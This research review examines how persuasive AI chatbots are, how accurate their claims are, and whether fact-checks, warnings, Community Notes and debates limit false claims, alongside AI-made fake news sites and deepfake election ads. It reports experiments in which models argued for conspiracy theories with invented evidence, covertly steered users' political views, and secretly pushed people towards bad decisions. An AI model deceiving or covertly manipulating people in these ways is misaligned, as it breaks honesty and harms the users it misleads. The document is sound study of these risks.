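### Accurate and inaccurate claims persuade about equally

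In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. They used an automated system to identify each checkable claim and check it by searching the web. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, compared with 89% for the number of all claims.

Participants also rated how much they thought their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between that rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, so people who suspected their partner of lying were hardly more likely to have heard falsehoods than those who didn't. Inaccurate claims were also as likely as accurate ones to leave people feeling they had learned a lot.

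The most persuasive settings often produced more false claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with the same automated method, after confirming on a sample that its results agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was instructed to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average one. The most persuasive combination made about 22 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average was about six claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate.

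The false claims seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason these settings worked. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and this did not make it more persuasive. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

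People can get a persuasive AI without a large company's help. The same researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would most change a listener's mind, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the freely available models, this method also made claims slightly less accurate. A large developer's rules for its own chatbot would not apply to a political operative running a model like this.

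A persuasive chatbot can still be accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an automated check rated 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate. The share ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across 60 issues. How many falsehoods a user sees depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the subject.

### When the conclusion is false

Both sides of a question such as the minimum wage have plenty of true facts to use, but a persuader arguing for something untrue has fewer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 Americans in the study named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of the theories were false.

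In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, though the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as giving better arguments and more new information than the one that argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

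The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It still talked people out of the theories about as well as before, but when it argued for them, belief rose by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of the earlier increase. Part of the reduction came from the roughly one in seven conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was much less convincing than before.

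A persuasive AI that states only true facts can still do harm, because it can choose facts that suggest something untrue. Suppose a chatbot tells residents that the county clerk's brother owns the company that won the road contract, that the clerk attended the meeting where it was approved, and that the vote took four minutes. All of that could be true of an honest contract, and a fact-checker would find no false statement. A newspaper could correct the impression by reporting that the company made the lowest bid.

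The final experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Of the claims each model made in favour of the theories, 41% of Claude's were false, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that making more false claims increases persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

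Participants in that experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When AI promoted a theory, people became only slightly more willing, if at all, to share a post supporting it. A resident persuaded by a chatbot that the clerk is corrupt may keep the thought to herself. That would limit the falsehood's spread, but it would also mean nobody had a chance to contradict it.

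### Who can do the checking?

Listeners who can't tell which claims are false would have to look them all up. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking 37 takes more than an hour, which few people would spend on a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A reporter or fact-checker could do the work once for thousands of people, and a developer could build a model that makes fewer false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy AI than on its audience.

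*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to distrust a bad adviser without outside help. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI system that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the AI was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others.

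When nobody told the students the correct answers, the assistant's record made almost no difference to whether they followed its advice. On the fifth question, 90% of those with the always-right assistant adopted its answer, and so did 89% of those with the always-wrong one. In a similar experiment that did reveal the answers, 95% followed the always-right assistant and 61% followed the always-wrong one.

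A later experiment randomly assigned whether students learned the correct answers. The fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and on it the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students it persuaded.

| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
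| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Seeing the correct answers protected students from an assistant with a bad record. Among students who didn't see them, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. But the answers also gave students reason to trust a reliable assistant, and 67% of those who had seen it prove right followed it when it made an error. People might likewise trust a chatbot that is accurate about national news, which many outlets check, when it is wrong about a county whose news nobody checks. Nobody has tested this, and physics puzzles are very different from political questions.

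The answers in this experiment settled the matter immediately, which journalism rarely does. A newspaper's correction may arrive a week later and leave room for argument. Claims made in private conversations are also harder to correct, because reporters usually don't know what the chatbot told each person. They can correct a claim that turns up in many conversations and reaches them through a complaint. Otherwise, listeners have to rely on what they had already read, or on outsiders who test the chatbot by asking it the same questions.

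### How long the effect lasts and how many people it reaches

Most of AI's effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

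The 2025 experiments followed people for only a month, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained at the end. A conversation in the week before a vote on a school levy would probably keep much of its effect until polling day, while one held the previous winter would have lost most of it. The follow-ups measured the effect of a few conversations, so they do not show the effect of talking to the same chatbot every day.

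The participants were also volunteers paid to discuss politics at length. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, recruited 3,160 registered voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued with one group against each person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

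Support for a $1,500 monthly payment moved about one point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on a broader scale of attitudes was just detectable. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved support by 21 points.

Participants saw little of the hidden persuasion. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. The mentions were also brief, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Even so, participants in this group were more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased and less willing to keep using it.

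These results support Simon and Altay's doubt that many people would have persuasive conversations with AI outside paid experiments. Politics is a small part of ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, that put elections or voting at about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026. This evidence is less informative about AI systems that can start the conversation themselves, such as those political campaigns already use to exchange text messages with voters.

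### People who know less about the issue

AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues put it at 7.0 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of knowledge in their sample, and 5.4 for someone three quarters of the way up. The only other trait of the 14 they tested that clearly changed the lead was how much a person initially agreed with the proposal.

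If losing a newspaper leaves people knowing less, this is a reason to expect AI to gain more influence where newspapers close. But the 1.6-point difference is small, and it is a difference in AI's advantage over human persuaders, not in AI's whole effect. If human persuaders also do better with less-informed people, AI's whole effect will differ between the two groups by more than 1.6 points, and if they do worse, by less. People who know little about politics also differ from others in ways a newspaper would not change, such as their interest in the subject.

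Losing a newspaper would probably move most people only part of the way from one group to the other, and mainly on local matters. Ang and colleagues found that after a local paper put up a paywall, people knew less about their county's economy but as much as before about the national economy. The 2026 experiments used national proposals, so these findings suggest that losing a county paper would do very little to help an AI system argue about national policy.

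Experiments on students by Jones and colleagues suggest that knowledge helps most when the claim is false. At the start of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it disagreed with students on questions they felt sure about. It changed the minds of 84% of those who were wrong, but only 57% of those who were right. When students felt unsure, it persuaded them as often with wrong answers as with right ones. A resident who has read about the road contract is like the students who were sure and right. If no reporter covered the contract, most residents would have no firm belief for the chatbot to overcome.

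## Do fact-checks, warnings and opposing arguments reduce the effect of false claims?

Experiments suggest that fact-checking changes both what people believe and how liars behave. But corrections change people's beliefs about the fact itself much more than their opinion of the politician who got it wrong.

### What a correction changes

In September and October 2020, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood worked with fact-checking groups in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom to test 22 fact-checks. They chose at random who saw the fact-checks, according to George Washington University's *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation*. A fact-check lowered belief in a false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the reductions were still detectable more than two weeks later.

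Reading the false claim once had raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points, a small effect that sceptics about misinformation would expect. The fact-checks lowered belief by far more than that, presumably because many people already found the claims plausible.

In *Beyond Detection* (2025), people who judged claims on their own were right about 63.6% of the false ones. People who first saw an article from Snopes, an American fact-checking site, were right about 85.6% and were less willing to share the false claims. The research reviewed in *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* contains little evidence that corrections make people cling harder to a false belief, as researchers once worried.

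A more common side effect is that people also become more doubtful of true statements. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested several ways of fighting misinformation in the United States and Poland. In the American sample, one of the best approaches lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 on the researchers' scale and belief in true ones by 0.11. Another lowered belief in both by almost the same amount, 0.14 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

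Corrections have less effect on votes than on beliefs. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues showed people misleading statements by Marine Le Pen about immigration and gave some of them a fact-check as well. The fact-check improved people's knowledge but did not reduce their support for her. Deepfakes seem to have a similar lasting effect. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which fake videos lowered support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

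A newspaper's closure therefore matters less when a fake does lasting damage even after a correction. A reporter could persuade most of her readers that the county clerk did not rig the road contract, but the clerk might still lose some of their votes.

### Do politicians lie less when someone checks?

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether the threat of fact-checking makes politicians more careful. In the months before the November 2012 election, they sent a series of letters to hundreds of randomly selected legislators in American states where PolitiFact had a local partner. The letters warned that questionable statements could damage their reputations and lose them their seats. According to the published version (2015), these legislators were substantially less likely than others to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy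 questioned in public.

Both groups of legislators faced the same fact-checkers, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not the effect of having fact-checkers. A legislator who said less in public would also have received fewer bad ratings.

An Italian experiment tested whether fact-checking discourages politicians from making false statements. Over ten weeks, Pagella Politica, the country's leading fact-checking group, publicly corrected false statements by ten mid-level politicians and promoted each correction online. Another 45 politicians served as a comparison, according to Guriev's (2023) discussion of the study. The number of false statements by the ten fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary, and stayed lower for at least two months, according to an early version of the study by Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio. Their latest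 version, *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026), also concludes that fact-checking discourages false statements. The size of the effect is uncertain because only ten politicians were fact-checked in the experiment.

Mattozzi and colleagues found that the politicians tended to replace their false statements with silence or with claims that nobody could verify, rather than with true ones. A clerk who fears the local reporter might stop claiming that her brother's company made the lowest bid and instead say that the county "got good value". Residents would hear fewer lies but learn no more about the contract.

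### Correcting what a chatbot said

In their conspiracy theory experiments, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had deceived them, then had an AI rebut each of the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points after the AI had raised it by 13.6, leaving it about six points below where it began. In the repeat with the ordinary GPT-4o, one participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

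These were ideal conditions for a correction. Everyone received it immediately, and it answered the exact claims they had heard. If only one in ten of the misled participants had received it, average belief would still have been about 11.7 points above the starting level. The main weakness of real corrections is probably that few of the people who need them see them.

Revealing a chatbot's motive after a conversation may reduce its influence less than answering its claims. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book after talking to an AI system and could keep it or take cash instead. They then learned which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points in one version of the experiment and by 1.2 in another, though the smaller drop could be chance. Learning about the sponsorship gave people no reason to think the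 book was bad, and some may simply have wanted it.

### Hearing both sides

A newspaper also protects readers by printing what an advocate left out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with AI on both sides. Participants chose which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft, was true. Roughly half began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short turns, and chose again.

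The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, the share did not clearly change (51.3% to 48.8%). The adviser defended the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, so the effects of its successful persuasion would have largely cancelled out.

The debate helped, but 57.6% accuracy is modest when guessing would give 50%. The improvement was smaller on a related question that the debate had not covered, and could have been due to chance. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), let participants question either debater and gave the debaters reference sources to cite. It also found that debate helped more than a single adviser.

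In both experiments, the two sides had equal skill and equal space. A resident hearing arguments about a school levy may not get that balance. If only one side reaches her, her situation is more like that of the people who talked to a single adviser.

### Warnings and labels

Warning people about AI would cost less than checking its claims and would not require local reporters, but whether a warning works depends on its content.

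Telling people that AI wrote a message barely changes how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote it, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The effect with the AI label differed from the effect with no label by 0.1 points, though nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was. Laws that require such labels, including the European Union's AI Act, may have other benefits, but they are unlikely to make AI text less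 persuasive.

A warning about one-sidedness has worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. All 3,208 participants then talked to a model that tried to change their political views. Those who saw the warning changed their views 48% less than those who did not. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no clear difference. The warning did not make people distrust AI in general.

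The 48% figure is an average of percentages across many topics. The warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who saw no warning. The two averages may weight topics differently, so the true reduction probably depends on the topic.

Other evidence suggests warnings matter less when an AI system argues about facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Warning them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the warning reduced the effect by up to about six points. Orchinik and Rand had cautioned that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs than for political opinions.

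*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) suggests that warnings may lead people to discount good evidence as well as one-sided arguments, which would make warnings less useful. In the experiment, ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was instructed to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

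This message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Of the participants who saw it, 22% abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who didn't. Those who saw it also wrote more and argued back more. It worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and a milder version without the picture was nearly as effective. The warning kept some people from correcting a false belief. A politician who wants supporters to ignore an accurate chatbot or newspaper can easily call it biased.

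People may need help while someone is misleading them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI assistant, such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant secretly steered them towards a bad choice. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without protection, and 30.4% of the time when a second AI system read the conversation and sent the person private warnings. The warnings worked best for the investment decision and least well for hiring. They also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the good choice an honest assistant recommended, because the second system sometimes mistook ordinary advice for manipulation.

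Training can help too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people act out how a language model learns, and this reduced by 42% the odds that an AI system would later persuade them. The result was only just statistically significant.

### Corrections written by users

Community Notes, the system that X developed and that Meta chose to replace fact-checkers in the United States, lets volunteers write a short correction to a post. Other volunteers rate whether it is helpful. A simple majority vote would favour whichever political side had more volunteers, so the software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

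rating = overall average + rater's generosity + match between the rater's and the note's viewpoints + quality of the note

The software estimates all four parts from past ratings, and X shows the note only if the last part, the note's quality score, is high enough. If everyone on the left finds a note helpful and everyone on the right does not, the match in viewpoints explains the ratings, so the score stays low. The score rises if both sides find the note helpful, because viewpoint cannot explain that agreement.

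Most proposed notes never reach the threshold. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel found in 2024 that a note that did cut further reposting of a misleading post by almost half and made the author much more likely to delete it. But they concluded that notes arrived too slowly to greatly reduce the spread of falsehoods, because much of a post's audience sees it in the first few hours.

Volunteers who write notes on X also rely on professional fact-checkers. In *Fact-checking works*, Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking group, reports that fact-checkers' articles were the third most cited source in all of X's notes in 2024. Notes that linked to them also found agreement across viewpoints more often. Maldita.es has an interest in this result, and the higher agreement may arise because fact-checkers choose claims that are easier to settle. Still, if fact-checking groups closed, volunteers would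 have to do more of the research themselves or cite weaker sources. Meta's switch from paid fact-checkers to volunteer notes could therefore weaken those notes, since it took money away from groups whose work the volunteers use.

The system is poorly suited to a rumour about a county clerk. A note needs ratings from enough people with different viewpoints, and a note on a post that a few hundred neighbours see may never get them. Someone also has to know what the bids were to write an accurate note.

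### Who gains by crying fake?

The clerk might be guilty and falsely claim that the recording of her is a fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such a claim helps a politician. In five experiments between 2021 and 2022, 15,287 Americans either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive remark. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version said that nobody can know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

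The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Politician's reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

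In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal opposed the politician if there was no reply, compared with 32% to 34% if there was one. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party.

These gains may have little to do with AI, because politicians could always deny a story. In the one experiment that compared calling a story misinformation with plainly denying it, the misinformation claim worked better by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. It beat an apology by 0.10. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also work better now that people expect fakes, but they could not test this in their experiments.

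Replies mostly failed to discredit true video evidence, but the last experiment took place in November 2022, before anyone could easily make a convincing fake video. The only reply that worked against video did so in that experiment, just after an election, when only 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021. None of the experiments tested audio alone, the most likely form of a secret recording of a county clerk.

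A politician's supporters may also dismiss genuine evidence without any prompting. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), people often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

Dismissing a real recording as AI-generated does not always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had generated a recording that investigators later showed to be authentic. Of 105 responses to his post, 91.4% expressed distrust of him and 1.9% accepted his claim, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026). Many people argued that AI could not have produced the inside jokes and local jargon. They relied on their own knowledge of the speakers, but also on a belief about the limits of AI that becomes less reliable every year.

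A fact-check can remove the liar's advantage. In one of the five experiments, the gain in support disappeared among participants who read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim of misinformation. But the gain in that experiment was only 0.08 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, so the fact-check had little to remove. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues also point out that some people do not look for fact-checks or trust the groups that write them.

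### The evidence for each kind of checking

Of the four ways checking could limit harm, correction has the strongest experimental support, with results from several countries and effects that last for weeks. Fewer experiments support deterrence, but they took place outside the laboratory and involved real politicians. Competing information modestly improves people's judgement when they hear both sides, but nobody has tested this with a local newspaper providing the second side. The only direct support for confirming genuine evidence is a single comparison that found a small effect.

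## Have AI-made fake news sites and videos filled the gap left by closed newspapers?

Partisan groups and Russian propagandists have built more than a thousand websites that look like American local newspapers, and AI has made it cheaper to fill such sites with articles. But nobody has shown that people whose newspaper closed now read these sites. The operators seem to choose places with close elections, whether or not those places still have a paper. AI-made videos probably reached far more people than these sites did in the 2026 midterm elections, because campaigns paid to show the videos.

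### A newspaper without reporters

The Alaska Navigator advertises "independent news covering the Last Frontier". It belongs to One Nation, a political group that works with the main fund for electing Republican senators and does not have to name its donors, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. The web address dates from March 2026, but the site has an article dated January, which someone added with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. In June the site published an article with no byline that credited Senator Dan Sullivan, then in a competitive race, with leading efforts against fentanyl trafficking. The article's only evidence was his vote for a bill that 83 other senators supported.

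One Nation runs at least five similar sites in other states with important Senate races. The Peach State Post in Georgia copied an Atlanta television station's entire report on corrupt city officials and presented it as its own. Genuine local stories help the political ones pass as news. Americans tend to trust local news, usually more than national news. A reader who would discount praise for a senator in a campaign ad may therefore accept it from what looks like a state newspaper.

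None of this requires AI. *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), by Columbia's Tow Center in *Columbia Journalism Review*, described a network of automated sites with conservative talking points, which grew to more than 1,200 sites by August 2020. *NELA-PS* (Horne and Gruppi, 2024) collected 7.9 million articles that 1,093 such sites published between March 2021 and January 2024. One operator, Metric Media, ran 967 of the sites. The articles averaged 134 words, compared with 517 at genuine local outlets, and software wrote many of them from sources such as federal data releases. The sites also copied about 36,000 articles from real local newsrooms.

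In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 1,265 fake local news sites in the United States, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers at the last count. Its *Sad Milestone* (2024) concluded that a website claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves out weekly papers, which make up most American newspapers, and gives a site that nobody reads the same weight as a large city's daily. Many of the fake sites also probably predate generative AI.

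There seems to be no comparable national total since then. The closest count covers only one Russian network. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that the network's operators had set up more than 300 sites by September 2025, many of them aimed at other countries.

### DC Weekly and the Dougan network

That network's likely operator is John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow after police investigated him for computer hacking and extortion. NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* attributes 167 sites to him. Some posed as big-city newspapers, such as the Chicago Chronicle and the Miami Chronicle. A New York Times profile, reprinted in West Hawaii Today (2024), reports that he used commercial AI tools to fill the sites with tens of thousands of articles.

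One of the earliest AI-made fake news sites was DC Weekly, which had invented journalists and a professional publishing template. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could study how AI changed the site because its operators started using it on an identifiable date. Until 20 September 2023, they copied stories word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on, they used a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes, one of which explained that the article "adopts a cynical tone" about the US government and NATO. Other notes showed that the model also scored stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

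The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. Other things, such as the number of staff, might have changed at the same time, but the leaked notes make AI the most likely cause.

To find out whether the switch to AI had lowered quality, researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the website equally credible either way. AI therefore gave the operators more articles without clearly making each one less convincing. The readers were survey volunteers, so the experiment doesn't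 measure how many people would have come across the site on their own.

Most of these articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. Its purpose was to publish a little over a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media accounts repeated it, including those of members of Congress. DC Weekly could spread the story without regular readers because other people could link to its page as if it were a newspaper report. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the study's researchers, says such sites "lend an aura of credibility" to a false story, according to The Week's *Russians are filling America's news shortage*.

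The BBC and Clemson exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, two and a half years after the current version of the site began. New sites using the same methods soon appeared. Foreign operators like these have little to fear from a local reporter, and an AI company can't stop them by closing an account. According to Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative*, the network has moved to freely available models such as Llama 3, on servers that Russian military intelligence pays for. The network has also invented a fact-checking organisation, which publishes in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

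### Do these sites do better where papers have closed?

Several commentators believe they have. The Week quotes one who thinks Russia is "actively looking for communities where newspapers have disappeared", and NewsGuard has described the sites as rushing in to fill the void. Neither gives readership figures. Greene and colleagues found no clear difference in visits to fake local news sites between counties with and without a newspaper, but their browsing records date from 2021, before generative AI was widely used.

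The choice of targets also suggests that the operators mainly care about elections. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reports an analysis of NewsGuard's list in which 45% of the sites were aimed at swing states. One Nation chose states with important Senate races, and Dougan used the names of cities that still have daily papers. Operators trying to win the Senate or weaken support for Ukraine have little reason to cover county government. A site could still be more convincing to people who have no real paper to compare it with, but nobody has tested that.

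Few people may read the sites directly. Le Monde judged the audience for Portal Kombat, a separate Russian network of nearly 200 sites in Europe, to be "very limited". One Nation had to advertise to attract readers, spending between $198,900 and $274,640 on Facebook and Instagram to promote its six sites.

Chatbots may spread such sites' claims to people who have never heard of the sites. In the weeks before the midterms, websites of unknown origin posed as local news in districts with important House races and promoted Democratic candidates. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT used these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Using such sites should matter most where chatbots have few genuine articles to use instead, as Waldman argued, but competitive House races attract plenty of coverage.

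Automated sites now operate in some places that have lost a newspaper. The Minuteman in Lexington, Massachusetts, is defunct, and four networks of AI-written local news cover the town, according to Kennedy (2026), in *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*. But Lexington also has the Observer, a startup with human reporters, one of whom counted the networks. Around Philadelphia, an AI operation appears to have taken over the websites of several local papers. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, found that at least three journalists on one site had author pages with other people's photographs and stories the journalists did not write. One of the three worked for WHYY, the public broadcaster that published the investigation, and could confirm that the page was false, whereas a town without a newsroom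 would have been less likely to find out.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made advertisements throughout the campaign. It published figures in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, in September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and in an October report that Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

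| Counted by | AI-made ads | Spending | Ads that did not disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. After the 2026 midterms, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total had reached $187 million and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

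These are undercounts, because AI ads that don't disclose their use of AI are hard to identify. The researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclosures, so the true share without one is probably even higher. But the $187 million total includes ads that used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a handshake, so much of the money may have paid for ads that weren't deceptive. Most of it bought airtime and online placement, so the total roughly indicates how widely people saw the ads, which a count of websites does not.

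Some of the ads attributed invented words to real people. In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon and saying that God was "non-binary". In Georgia, a Republican group showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, without disclosing that AI had made the scenes. Solender (2026) lists these and other ads in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, and notes that four states prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads, 27 more require some disclosure, and no federal law specifically covers them.

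An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, carried written and spoken notices that AI had helped make it. It still used fabricated scenes, showing him in a family photograph that never existed and playing a board game with cards such as "Death to America".

The sponsors broadcast these fakes openly and the candidates answered them, so no reporter was needed to discover them. Reporters did correct what the fakes implied. In June, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026), published by PolitiFact, showed how a conservative group's AI-made ads had distorted Talarico's words and positions. The race was among the most closely scrutinized in the country, but that did not stop the fakes, and his opponents were still using AI against him in the autumn.

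### Who caught the hidden ones?

Fabrications that hide their source are a better test of fact-checking. In late October two videos, probably Russian, attacked Talarico and Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The one about Brown imitated a newscast and attributed an allegation to his former intern Haya Akbik, using her real name and photograph. Associated Press reporters contacted Akbik, who said the claims were "completely made up" (*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, MPR News, 2026). Linvill linked the accounts that spread the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had attacked Kamala Harris in 2024. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated or altered both videos.

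The Associated Press published this on 28 October, six days before the election. By then X had removed the original posts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares. That is a small number for a statewide race, though share counts don't measure how many people watched.

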